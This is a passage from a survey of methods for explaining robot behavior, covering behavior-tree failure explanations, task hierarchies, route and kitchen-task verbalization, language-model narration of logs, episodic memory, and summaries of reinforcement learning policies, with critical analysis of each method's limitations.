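| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above with a different name | "I recharge in order to charge up." |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest subtree above | "My subgoal is to get ready." |
| What is your goal? | The root | "My overall goal is to get the parcel." |
| How do you achieve your goal? | The first named nodes below the root | "I need to get ready and fetch the parcel." |

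To explain a failure, the robot searches up the tree for a fallback whose first child failed or for a node that is retrying something. It then searches down from there for the action or condition that failed. When the Fetch robot failed to look at the chuck, the clamp that holds the gear in a machine, it could report that it was unable to insert the gear because "look at chuck" failed, and could add that it was trying again.

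This algorithm can report a failure when nothing has gone wrong. If somebody asks the delivery robot while it is recharging whether there is a problem, the algorithm finds a fallback, "get ready", whose first child failed. The robot would answer that it could not get ready because "battery charged" failed. But the robot is getting ready at that moment, as its engineer intended. The algorithm can't distinguish a check that chooses between two normal courses of action from an attempt that went wrong.

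### What the behavior tree leaves out

Many nodes in a behavior tree exist only for technical reasons. A retry node, for instance, can have only one child, so an engineer who wants the robot to repeat two steps has to group them under a nameless sequence node. Han and colleagues skip nameless nodes and nodes that only modify another node's result. They also divide the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions, so that explanations don't reproduce its full depth.

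The answers then depend on the names that remain. In a taxi simulation, the program gives the explanation "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." This passes the algorithm's check that the two names differ, because one includes the word "go". Failure reports also give only the name of the failed task. From "Lift torso failed", the user can't tell whether the motor overheated or something was in the way.

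The tree also doesn't contain the reasons for preferring one course of action to another. In one example, the taxi takes three extra steps to avoid a toll. Han and colleagues propose showing the taxi's tree next to the one a person expected, with the differences highlighted. The person can then see where the routes differ, but still needs to know that a toll counts as worse than three extra steps. Han and colleagues did not test any of their answers with users, and say that the choice of questions needs testing too.

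Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) point out in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* that the 2021 algorithms can't explain why the robot didn't do something, or identify which facts about the situation led to its decision. Their solution requires more information from the engineer, who has to declare which variables each action or condition reads, which ones it can change, and which actions it can choose.

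The program combines these declarations with the tree to build a causal model, with variables for whether each node ran, what it decided and the status it returned. Some of the connections between variables follow from the tree's structure. In a sequence, each node after the first runs only if the one to its left succeeded, while in a fallback it runs only if the one to its left failed. The engineer can also describe how variables in the robot's environment affect each other.

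The program answers "why A and not B?" by searching for a change to the situation it recorded that would have led to B. In the researchers' example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. It explains that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The delivery robot could similarly tell its user that it would have driven straight to the storeroom if the battery had been at 24.0 volts or more. If the engineer has included the effect of overnight docking, the robot could also trace the low battery to the missed charge.

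Love and colleagues report that their method produces correct explanations in real time on a range of simulated trees. However, it assumes that each node always does the same thing in the same situation, which may not be true of a robot arm that sometimes drops a parcel. The engineer's declarations also have to be accurate. If she doesn't list the battery among the things that picking up depends on, the program can't identify it as a cause.

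A robot can also explain a failure before it happens. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compare a reactive system, which uses a behavior tree, with a proactive system that predicts failures. The proactive system can explain a predicted failure by giving the evidence for it, so it doesn't have to rely on the name of a failed node.

### Would a person group the steps this way?

Bercher, Höller and colleagues write in *User-Centered Planning* that people also plan by refining complex tasks step by step. That seems plausible, but two people who plan this way can still divide the same task differently. An upward explanation helps only if the user recognizes the task that the planner names.

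Engineers have other reasons for choosing tasks. Bercher and colleagues note that a hierarchy can reduce the planner's search by giving it ready-made solutions to parts of the problem. Their example is connecting the Blu-ray player to the amplifier, which a person might also treat as one task. But suppose the delivery robot's engineer notices that the robot nearly always drives to the storeroom after recharging. She could combine these two steps into a task called "west loop" so that the planner has fewer combinations to try. The robot would then explain that it was recharging to complete the west loop. This explanation would be correct under the rules for proofs, but most people would group recharging with the drive to the dock.

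When the home-theater assistant could give several instructions next, it preferred one that continued with the same signal, because the researchers thought users would find this order more intuitive. They had to write a rule for this that was specific to the home-theater task, rather than rely on the assistant's hierarchy to decide which steps belong together.

A tree also assigns each step to one task, even if the step serves two. Suppose the delivery robot also has to collect the mail, which is at the dock. Since the robot is going there anyway, the planner uses a method for collecting mail that doesn't include the drive. In the tree, "drive to the dock" belongs only to "get ready". A user who hears an explanation based on the tree may think that the robot can skip the trip when its battery is full. The causal links show both purposes, because being at the dock allows the robot to recharge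 and to pick up the mail.

Goal recognition programs, which infer what someone is trying to do from her actions, can go wrong when behavior doesn't fit an engineer's hierarchy. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a cook who picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes on making soup. If no method for making soup includes a plate, a strict HTN recognizer rules out soup as her goal. The paper's framework instead assigns each goal a probability, so soup can remain a candidate despite the plate.

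Zhang and colleagues' model also assumes that people prefer ways of breaking down a task that take less effort, such as those with fewer subtasks. They support this assumption with work by Correa and colleagues on human problem solving. But this general preference doesn't show that people would choose the tasks in a particular planning model. A more direct test would be to have people divide a robot's plan into tasks themselves and compare their tasks with the planner's.

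### Orders that have no reason

Even when the tasks make sense to the user, their order may be arbitrary, because a planner that returns a single sequence has to put every action before or after every other. In a firefighting example from Togarepi and colleagues, a plan could dispatch the ground crew before the helicopter even though neither action affects the other, so there would be no reason to give a user who asked why the crew goes first.

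Togarepi and colleagues remove needless ordering constraints from a finished HTN plan while keeping its hierarchy. Their simpler algorithm examines each pair of ordered actions. It keeps the order if a method requires it or if the actions interfere, for example when one makes true a fact the other needs. A second, more thorough algorithm searches for the smallest set of constraints that keeps the plan valid.

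On 71 benchmark problems, the simpler algorithm reduced the average number of constraints from 133.9 to 120.7, and the thorough one reduced it to 120.5, both about 10%. The reduction varied widely by type of problem. Both algorithms removed about 28% of the constraints in satellite problems but none in one other set.

The two algorithms are meant to make plans more flexible and faster to execute, and the paper makes no claims about explanation. They could still help an explanation system recognize when the order of steps has no purpose. But both algorithms treat every order specified in a method as mandatory. If an engineer, out of habit, wrote a method that sends the ground crew first, the algorithms would keep that constraint, and the system could explain it only by pointing to the method.

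## Narrating what a robot did at a chosen level of detail

After a robot carries out a plan, its log contains much more than the names of the steps. The delivery robot's log might include its position several times a second, its battery voltage, and the time it reached the dock. Someone who was away may want only a short account of what happened, so the robot has to choose which parts of the log to report and how to word them, even if nobody has asked why it did anything.

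Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, organized these choices for a mobile robot that carries objects and accompanies visitors at Carnegie Mellon University. They call the set of possible narrations of one experience the verbalization space. The user chooses a narration through three settings:

- **Abstraction** is the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, Level 2 uses angles, distances and times, Level 3 uses left and right turns, and Level 4 uses named places such as corridors and kitchens.
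- **Locality** is the part of the route to cover: all of it, one region (a building or a floor), or the area around one landmark.
- **Specificity** is the amount of detail. A General Picture describes the route as a whole, a Summary describes each floor, and a Detailed Narrative describes each stretch of the route.

With four vocabularies, three localities and three amounts of detail, there are 36 combinations.

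### From a route to a narration

The robot's map consists of points joined by straight edges, each with a distance and a travel time. The researchers labeled some of the points with room numbers and room types, and listed which points belong to each corridor and bridge.

In their main example, the robot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher wants a Detailed Narrative of the whole route, using named places. The algorithm takes six steps:

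1. **Choose the vocabulary.** Level 4 calls for the names of places.
2. **Annotate the route.** The program labels each point on the route with the place it belongs to.
3. **Cut the route.** It keeps only the part that the user wants to hear about, which here is everything.
4. **Divide the route into segments.** It merges neighboring points with the same label. This leaves seven segments: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor and the second office.
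5. **Narrate each segment.** It fills in a sentence template, such as "I went through the [corridor]", and picks among similar verbs at random to avoid repetition.
6. **Join the sentences.** It links them with "then".

Other settings produce very different accounts of the same trip. The last narration below is from the paper, and the others follow its rules:

| Vocabulary | Part of the route | Detail | Narration |
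|---|---|---|---|
| Named places | All | General Picture | "I started from office 3201 and reached office 7416." |
| Named places | All | Summary | "On the third floor, I went from office 3201 to the elevator. On the seventh, I went from the elevator to office 7416." |
| Turns | Seventh floor | Detailed Narrative | "I went straight, turned left, went straight and turned right", with the distance of each stretch |
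| Angles and distances | Seventh floor | General Picture | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." |

Rosenthal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 24 random routes, half of them on a single floor, and counted the words and numbers in all 864 narrations. Detailed Narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, while Summaries averaged 14 to 21 and General Pictures 10 to 18. The settings therefore change the output, but word counts don't measure whether a narration suits the person who asked for it.

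### Are the three settings independent?

Rosenthal and colleagues describe the settings as orthogonal, meaning that a user can change one without affecting the others. The program does accept every combination, but some combinations produce the same narration. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, lists what the robot reports when the user asks about a whole route:

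| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Picture | first and last coordinates | total distance and time | total distance and time | first and last landmarks |
| Summary | first and last coordinates on each floor | distance and time on each floor | distance and angles on each floor | first and last landmarks on each floor |
| Detailed Narrative | first and last coordinates, time for each edge | angle of each turn, distance and time for each edge | direction of each turn, distance for each edge | every landmark on the way |

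In a General Picture, Levels 2 and 3 are identical. A Summary has one statement per floor, so for a single-floor route the program generates the same text as for a General Picture. The two should also match when a user asks about only one floor of a longer route, or about the area around a landmark.

These overlaps reduce the 36 combinations to 25 different narrations on a route with several floors: 11 of the whole route, 7 of a single floor and 7 of the area around a landmark. On a single-floor route, asking about that floor is the same as asking about the whole route, which leaves 14.

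The vocabulary also affects the narration's length. General Pictures and Summaries were longer with named places than with distances or turns, because landmarks take more words to describe. A user who switches to everyday language may therefore get a longer narration without asking for more detail.

A bigger problem is that the abstraction setting changes which facts the robot reports, as well as the words it uses. Suppose a visitor finds "56.18 meters" too technical and switches to named places. She hears that the robot went from the elevator to office 7416, but no longer learns how far it went or how long it took. "A short trip of about a minute" would probably suit her better, but none of the 36 combinations produces it. The detailed narration with named places also leaves out every turn, so she might struggle to follow the route herself.

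### Requests for a different narration

Few users would ask for "Level 4, Global Environment, General Picture", so Perera and colleagues wanted the robot to work out the settings from conversation (*Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, 2016). *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as learning a mapping from dialogue to the verbalization space.

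Such a mapping must handle requests that could refer to several settings. If the robot has said only that it went from office 3201 to office 7416, "tell me more" could mean the places in between or the distance and time. "Tell me more about the seventh floor" changes the locality, but presumably also the specificity, because a General Picture of that floor would be as short as the first narration. The right response also depends on the previous narration. After a Detailed Narrative of the whole route, the robot has no higher specificity to move to, so a user who asks for more must want something else.

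### Answers that a user can check

A user sometimes wants a single fact from months of logs. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes how Carnegie Mellon's CoBot robots can answer questions about their travel time and distance, such as how long deliveries usually take.

The program first labels the key words. In this question, "usually" indicates an operation (taking the average), "how long" a quantity (time) and "deliveries" a type of task. It then looks up what each phrase meant in earlier questions, and prompts the user for any meaning it can't find. Finally, it builds a query that selects records from the log and computes their maximum, minimum, average or sum.

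Perera and Veloso collected 140 questions from 20 people and used 133 of them. The labeling averaged an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, when tested on people whose questions were not used in training. The robot started with no known phrases, and by the end of the experiment it correctly interpreted about five out of every seven questions without asking for help.

The user cannot check a bare answer such as "42 seconds", so the robot adds the date of the trip, when it left, which office it passed and when it arrived. If the user asks for a total, the robot also gives the number of tasks, the longest, the shortest and the average.

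The paper's examples show, apparently by accident, that such details can expose errors. One answer reports that 14 tasks took 2,163 seconds in total and 145.50 on average, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. Another gives 42 seconds for the shortest task the robot ever executed, while two others mention tasks of 4 seconds, so these three answers can't all be right unless they come from different logs.

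A user could find both problems without opening a log, but she can only check whether the numbers agree. If the robot failed to record a task, its count, total and average could all be consistent and still be wrong. The evaluation covered only how well the robot understood questions, so it's unclear how often people would check the answers.

### Reasons behind the route

None of these answers explains why the robot chose its route. Selvaraj gives the example of a robot that arrives by way of Fifth Avenue. Naming the street describes the route, while adding that it was the shortest way explains the choice. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017) object in *WHY* that route verbalization relies on a labeled map and does not explain the robot's reasoning.

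Their system, also called WHY, explains a robot's choice of movement using the scores that determined it. Several procedures, called Advisors, rate each possible movement from 0 to 10. For example, one gives higher ratings to movements towards the target, and another to movements that stay far from obstacles. The robot chooses the movement with the highest total. To keep the explanation short, WHY mentions an Advisor only if its rating of the chosen movement differs enough from its ratings of the other movements.

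This rule can leave out an important reason. In the paper's example, four movements have total scores of 5, 19, 21 and 22. The Advisor that favors approaching the target gives the winning movement 10 and the others at most 1, so WHY mentions it. The Advisor that avoids obstacles also gives the winner 10, but it gives two other movements 8 and 9, so WHY leaves it out, even though the top two movements would have tied at 12 without this Advisor.

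### From routes to kitchen work

Zhu and colleagues extended verbalization to ARMAR-III, a humanoid kitchen robot that can grasp objects, pour and wipe tables. The user can ask about a particular time or object, which serves the same purpose as locality. A new setting, the semantic level, determines whether the robot narrates its task, the actions in its plan, or individual movements detected by its sensors. The abstraction and specificity settings apply only when the user chooses individual movements.

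In a concise narration at the level of planned actions, the robot reports that it picked up a green cup with its right hand, which took 4 seconds. The detailed narrations give distances in millimeters to six decimal places. In one, the robot reports that its right hand moved 44.345375 mm from the center of the table to a corner, but these places are about 800 mm apart on its map. The program describes movements using nearby marks and marks in the direction of movement, so a small movement towards the corner can sound like a movement all the way there.

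In another narration, the robot rotates by about 223 degrees, which is the difference between its first and last headings. The log entry doesn't record which way the robot turned, so it may have rotated only about 137 degrees in the other direction.

These errors complicate the main argument for templates, which is that the resulting text contains only what is in the log. Filling in a template can't add an extra cup, but the program first has to turn coordinates into names and compute quantities, and it can make mistakes in either step.

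Zhu and colleagues tested their system in simulation and reported no user ratings. They say moving it to another kitchen requires new maps and adjusted templates. Canal and colleagues (2022) aimed for a more general method in *PlanVerb*, which verbalizes and summarizes task plans independently of the domain. Planning models are a useful starting point because they already name the actions and objects. For example, "drive", "lobby" and "dock" supply most of the words in "I drove from the lobby to the dock". A robot without such a model needs another source for these words.

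### Narration by language models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, list PlanVerb among the approaches that rely on engineered templates, often together with symbolic models of the robot's behavior. Their own system, RONAR, uses a language model and requires neither. It works in three stages:

1. **Select key events.** The program looks for large changes in the camera image or the robot's joints, and for moments when the robot moves to a new stage of its task.
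2. **Summarize each event.** It writes separate summaries of the surroundings, the robot's internal state and its progress through the task.
3. **Write the narration.** The language model combines these summaries, taking into account what it has already told the user.

The user chooses one of three modes. Alert mode reports only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a concise summary without numbers or the names of robot parts. Debug mode includes all the details.

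Going from Info to Debug makes the narration both longer and more technical, whereas the verbalization space lets a user change length and technicality separately. But Alert mode selects information by importance, which the verbalization space doesn't do. For example, if a blocked corridor delayed the delivery robot, a General Picture would include the delay in the total time without mentioning the obstacle.

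The language model describes only key events, so its account can leave out something important that the program didn't select. Wang and colleagues tested this on recordings of a home robot doing four household tasks. With all three kinds of data and a low threshold for what counts as a change, the program kept an average of about 251 of 1,018 frames per recording and captured 74% of the failures. With the highest threshold, it kept 19 frames and captured 62%.

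Twenty-four people rated the resulting narrations on a five-point scale. RONAR's narrations averaged 4.50 overall, compared with 4.13 for those a language model wrote directly from the raw sensor data. Participants also used four interfaces to work out when and why the robot had failed in four recordings. They were most accurate with RONAR's narrations, and much faster than with video alone. Adding the raw sensor data to the video did not make them more accurate.

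This supports summarizing a log before showing it to people, although four recordings of one task are a small sample. The study compared methods and interfaces, not modes, so it doesn't show whether experts do better with Debug mode or novices with Info mode.

Language models can make narrations more fluent, but they can also add things that did not happen. From the delivery robot's log, a template might produce "I drove to the dock and recharged for 20 minutes." A language model might add that the morning round had drained the battery, which sounds plausible but may not be in the log. Participants rated RONAR's narrations for naturalness, informativeness and coherence. An invented cause could improve all three ratings if nobody noticed that it was false. (A related problem arises when a language-model agent describes its own behavior.)

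### Remembering months of work

A log of several months is too long to narrate from start to finish. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation* (2022) describes a neural network that encodes past episodes as numbers, finds the ones relevant to a question and generates an answer. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues point out in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) that trained systems of this kind need large amounts of data. Their alternative, H-EMV, uses existing language models to organize and search the robot's memory.

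H-EMV stores the robot's history as a tree. The lowest level contains images, sound and joint positions. The levels above it describe which objects were where, then events, then goals. A language model groups neighboring goals and summarizes each group, then does the same with the summaries until one summary covers the whole history.

When a user asks a question, the language model starts with only the top summary and opens the branches that look relevant. It may need only a high-level summary to answer a question about the robot's day, but may go down to a single image for a question about a detail. The question therefore determines the level of detail, and the user doesn't have to choose any settings.

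The researchers tested H-EMV on simulated household recordings joined into histories of up to 100 episodes. With 50 episodes, it answered 37% of questions correctly and used about 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads). When the language model was given the whole history as text, it answered 24% correctly and used about a million tokens. With 100 episodes, the full history no longer fit into the model's input, but H-EMV still answered 34% correctly.

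On 3.3 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, a newer humanoid robot, the best version of H-EMV answered 43% of 30 questions correctly and 70% at least partly correctly. Giving a different language model the full text history also produced 43% correct answers, but only 53% that were at least partly correct. With that second model, H-EMV answered 33% correctly and 73% at least partly correctly.

The scoring doesn't separate out invented details. An answer with too much detail counts as correct if the extra details are true and as partly correct if they are false, so the 70% can include answers that combine a true statement with something that never happened. The scores also don't show whether an answer was suitably detailed, since overly detailed ones can still count as correct.

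Bärmann and colleagues examined the 20 ARMAR-7 answers that were not fully correct in one version. Nineteen involved problems finding the right part of the tree, and seven involved problems building it, including summaries that were misleading or too broad, such as "performed various actions". A summary that broad may be true, but it doesn't help the language model decide whether to open that branch.

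A follow-up system, described in *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026), also deletes some of its memories. It gives each part of the tree a lifetime, for example 15 minutes for raw observations and a day for goals. Higher-level summaries last longer. When something expires, a language model estimates its relevance and either extends its lifetime or deletes it. A week later, the delivery robot might remember that it fetched a parcel, but not the battery voltage that made it recharge first.

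The language model bases these decisions on rules learned from users' feedback. In tests, the researchers asked about something the robot had probably forgotten, told it to remember such things, and later asked about a similar event. In the first round, the versions that forgot answered about half as many questions correctly as a comparable version that forgot nothing. In the second round, on 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 recordings, the full system did better than the version that forgot nothing.

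The paper reports that forgetting reduces memory size by 45% and computation per question by 35% while maintaining accuracy. The first-round results suggest that forgetting maintains accuracy only after users have told the robot what matters to them. Users may not know this in advance, especially if they become interested in a detail only after something goes wrong.

The system ran on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New experiences took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, and 7.2 minutes at most, which is acceptable for questions about the previous day. Errors are harder to manage because an object the robot misidentifies can end up in the higher-level summaries. If the robot then deletes the original observation, neither the user nor the language model can check the summary against it.

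## Summarizing the policy of a reinforcement learning agent

A robot's log covers only situations the robot has been in. Someone deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised also needs to know what it would do in other situations, for example if its battery ran low halfway through a delivery. They can't learn this from a plan, because a plan is one sequence of actions from one starting state. Chakraborti and colleagues contrast a plan with a policy, which gives an action for every state the agent could be in.

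Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. As in planning, the agent moves between states by taking actions. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

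Explaining a reinforcement learning policy is harder than explaining a plan. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) points out that a trained agent usually provides its next action and an estimate of future reward, but not the action's outcome or the actions that will follow. The policy is often a neural network, so it has no preconditions or named subtasks that an explanation could use. Listing every state is also impractical, because 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states.

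One approach is to make the policy itself readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn a policy as a decision tree or an equation, or train a decision tree to imitate an existing policy. A summary instead leaves the policy unchanged and shows the user a few examples of the agent's behavior or a simplified map of the policy.

### Showing important moments

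Sports scouts judge players from video highlights, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, do something similar for agents. Their program runs the agent in simulation and saves short clips around the most important states. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot had learned its job by trial and error. It earned 100 points for getting the parcel on board and lost 1 point per minute. Falling down the stairs or hitting a person cost 100 points and ended the run. Here are three invented states:

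| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lobby, battery low | drive to dock 74, drive to storeroom 70 | 4 | 4 |
| Beside the stairs, battery charged | pass on the left 95, pass on the right 94, drive down the stairs −100 | 195 | 1 |
| Person steps into the corridor, battery charged | stop 94, drive on −100 | 194 | 194 |

If the summary has room for only one clip, HIGHLIGHTS selects the one at the stairs. It shows the viewer that the robot avoids falling down them, which she probably assumed. She would learn more from seeing the robot stop for a person. HIGHLIGHTS ranks the lobby last because choosing the wrong direction there wastes only four minutes, even though the trip to the dock is the behavior most likely to puzzle her.

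*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem in a small version of Pac-Man. The measure favored states where Pac-Man was right next to food, because eating the food is worth much more than moving away from it, but few people would need help deciding what to do in those states.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, since the agent would never consider the worst one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a variant by Huber and colleagues that subtracts the second-best value instead. This moves the stairs to the bottom of the table and the person to the top. Neither formula includes what the viewer already expects, so neither can reflect that the lobby would surprise her.

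Both formulas also depend on the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. A robot that hadn't learned that stairs are dangerous might value driving down them at 93. The gap would then be only 2 points, so the summary would probably leave out the robot's worst flaw. Amir and Amir recognize this problem for poorly trained agents and suggest combining the importance values of several agents.

Another problem is repetition. If a robot often passes the stairs, states near the stairs could fill the whole summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the program, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A second state near the stairs would therefore replace the first or be left out, and the state with the person in the corridor would stay in the summary.

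*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for going beyond value gaps. It describes the clips that HIGHLIGHTS selects as representative of an agent's best performance, and looks for other kinds of moments that would help viewers understand the agent's limitations too.

### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty online participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Every summary had five clips from HIGHLIGHTS, from random moments or from the start of play.

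The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The opening clips misled participants when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on.

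A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original version. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the ghosts caught the 200-game agent. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other pairs, and both did better than random clips.

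Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

Choosing the better player is also easier than predicting what it will do. Some participants judged the agents by how much of the maze they had cleared, which gives little information about how they play. Someone could choose the better player this way without being able to predict any of its moves.

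Later work changed what the clips show. *I Don't Think So* selects states in which two agents would act differently, as Amir and Amir had proposed for users who want to compare agents. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into its sources. In the lobby, driving to the dock is worth 100 points for the parcel minus 26 for time, and driving to the storeroom is worth 100 minus 30. The viewer could see that both routes deliver the parcel and that the robot saves four minutes by driving to the dock.

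### Grouping states into a graph

Topin and Veloso summarize a policy with an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats similarly, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The graph can leave out different facts for each group, whereas state abstraction removes the same facts from the entire planning model.

The program builds the graph from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. These are often left over from training, so the program discards any in which the current policy would act differently. It then takes four steps:

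1. Group the states by the action the agent takes in them.
2. Measure how much each yes-or-no feature matters within each group.
3. Find the group with the most important feature and split it into states with and without that feature. Repeat this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
4. Draw the arrows. If 30% of the transitions from one group lead to another, the arrow between them has a probability of 0.3.

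A feature matters if it changes the state value, the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the average values of the states in a group with and without feature $f$, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the shares of those states. The importance of the feature is the size of

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Suppose the delivery robot works in a building with two wings, each with a dock and a storeroom. Recharging, driving to the storeroom in the same wing and picking up the parcel take 24 minutes in total, as before. Driving to the storeroom in the other wing takes 10 minutes longer. With the rewards above, the state of a robot about to recharge is worth 76 points if the parcel is in the same wing and 66 if it is in the other.

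If the parcel is always in the north storeroom and the robot uses each dock half the time, the importance of "at north dock" is $10 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. With a threshold of 1, the program splits the recharging states into a north group and a south group. The importance of "lobby lights on" is zero, so the program doesn't split the states by whether the lights are on.

The same graph provides both general and specific explanations. A user can follow the arrows to see that a robot recharging at the south dock will next drive to the north storeroom and pick up the parcel. She can also look up which features the program used to form the group. Changing one of those features would move the robot into another group, but changing the lights would not. The robot might still take the same action in the other group. In this example, it recharges at both docks.

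Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task in which some items require others as parts. In one graph, a node contained every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and in those states the agent made item 1. Item 1 requires exactly those two parts, so an operator could use the node to check that the agent had learned this requirement.

For problems with 32,768 states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time after receiving transitions from 10% of the states. With transitions from 80% of the states, its accuracy was 98.7%. The graphs also stayed small. As the problems grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes rose more slowly than the number of items.

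These tests involved no people, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the evidence for the graphs' interpretability was computational. The task was also unusually favorable to the method, because Topin and Veloso could run a standard algorithm until its state values stopped changing. A neural network's estimates of those values would contain errors, which could make the program split groups in the wrong places.

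### Groups that hide different behavior

Even with perfect values, the program can merge states in which the agent goes on to do different things. Suppose the parcel is now equally likely to be in either storeroom, and every combination of dock and storeroom is equally common:

| | Parcel in north storeroom | Parcel in south storeroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at north dock | 76 | 66 | 71 |
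| Robot at south dock | 66 | 76 | 71 |
| Average | 71 | 71 | |

The average is 71 whichever dock the robot is at and whichever storeroom contains the parcel. Both features therefore have an importance of zero, and all four states stay in one group. After recharging, the robot always drives to the storeroom that contains the parcel, but the graph shows only that it drives to the north storeroom half the time and to the south storeroom the other half. A user might conclude that it picks a storeroom at random.

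Topin and Veloso argue that if no feature is important, the agent treats the states the same and they should be grouped together. But their formula tests one feature at a time, so it misses features that matter only in combination.

The arrows are ambiguous for the same reason. A 50% arrow could mean that the policy is random, that the world is unpredictable, or that the group contains states with different futures. To predict several steps ahead, the program has to assume that the next group depends only on the current one. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when production steps always had the same outcome. When the steps only sometimes used up parts, accuracy fell steadily but not dramatically with each further step.

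### Describing the groups in words

A node that consists of a number and a list of features is not much use to most people. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) developed a way for users to ask about a robot's behavior and get answers in ordinary language. According to Topin and Veloso, Hayes and Shah's system learns a model from demonstrations and relies on an operator to specify the important variables and functions.

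Hayes and Shah's method describes a set of states using predicates such as "the cart is moving left". McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) explain in *CAPS* that the method includes a predicate only if it is true in every state in the set, so a single exception rules it out. They found that this often left nothing to report.

Their own system, CAPS, includes a predicate if it is true in a large enough share of the states. It joins two predicates with "or" if they can't both be true at once or are only weakly correlated, and with "and" if they are strongly correlated. Both methods described groups of states in Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. For one group, the older method produced no description, while the CAPS description included "cart is either moving left or right". This adds little, since a moving cart must move left or right. Because of the threshold, a CAPS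 description can also be false for some of the states it covers.

CAPS forms its groups with a clustering tree, using fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behavior. The tree has a few large groups near the top and many small ones further down. The program selects a level by adding up penalties for inaccurate state values, uncertainty about which action the agent takes within a group, and the number of groups. A user who wants more or less detail can choose another level.

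Unlike Topin and Veloso's groups, a CAPS group can contain states in which the agent takes different actions. To see how much this reduces accuracy, McCalmon and colleagues compared each graph's action with the agent's actual choice over about 2,000 steps. CAPS was about as accurate as two earlier kinds of graph, or more accurate, in every environment except a grid navigation task, where Topin and Veloso's method could effectively memorize which action belonged to which state.

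### Summarizing a policy by its subgoals

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) restores the missing subtasks by identifying policy landmarks, which are facts that a policy always makes true on the way to its goal. In the paper's example, a digital assistant produces a policy for catching a flight, with many branches for possible delays. The summary reduces this to reaching the station, the shuttle station, the airport and gate 10, in that order, and then boarding the plane. A policy landmark need not be necessary for the task. For example, every run of a policy might include a taxi even though the traveler could reach the airport without one.

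To find these landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simplified planning problem with one action for each state the policy can reach. Each action makes true every fact that could result from the agent's choice in that state, and no action makes anything false. Every real run then has a matching plan in the simplified problem, so a fact that every simplified plan needs must occur in every real run. The program can miss some landmarks because the simplified problem also allows plans that match no real run. A larger version, with a separate action for each possible outcome, finds all the landmarks.

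In a set of driving problems with unreliable tires, policies reached 3,973 states on average and had about six landmarks besides the initial and goal facts, while the tasks themselves had none. In a version of BlocksWorld with exploding blocks, policies reached about 105 states and had 8.8 landmarks, compared with 5.2 for the tasks.

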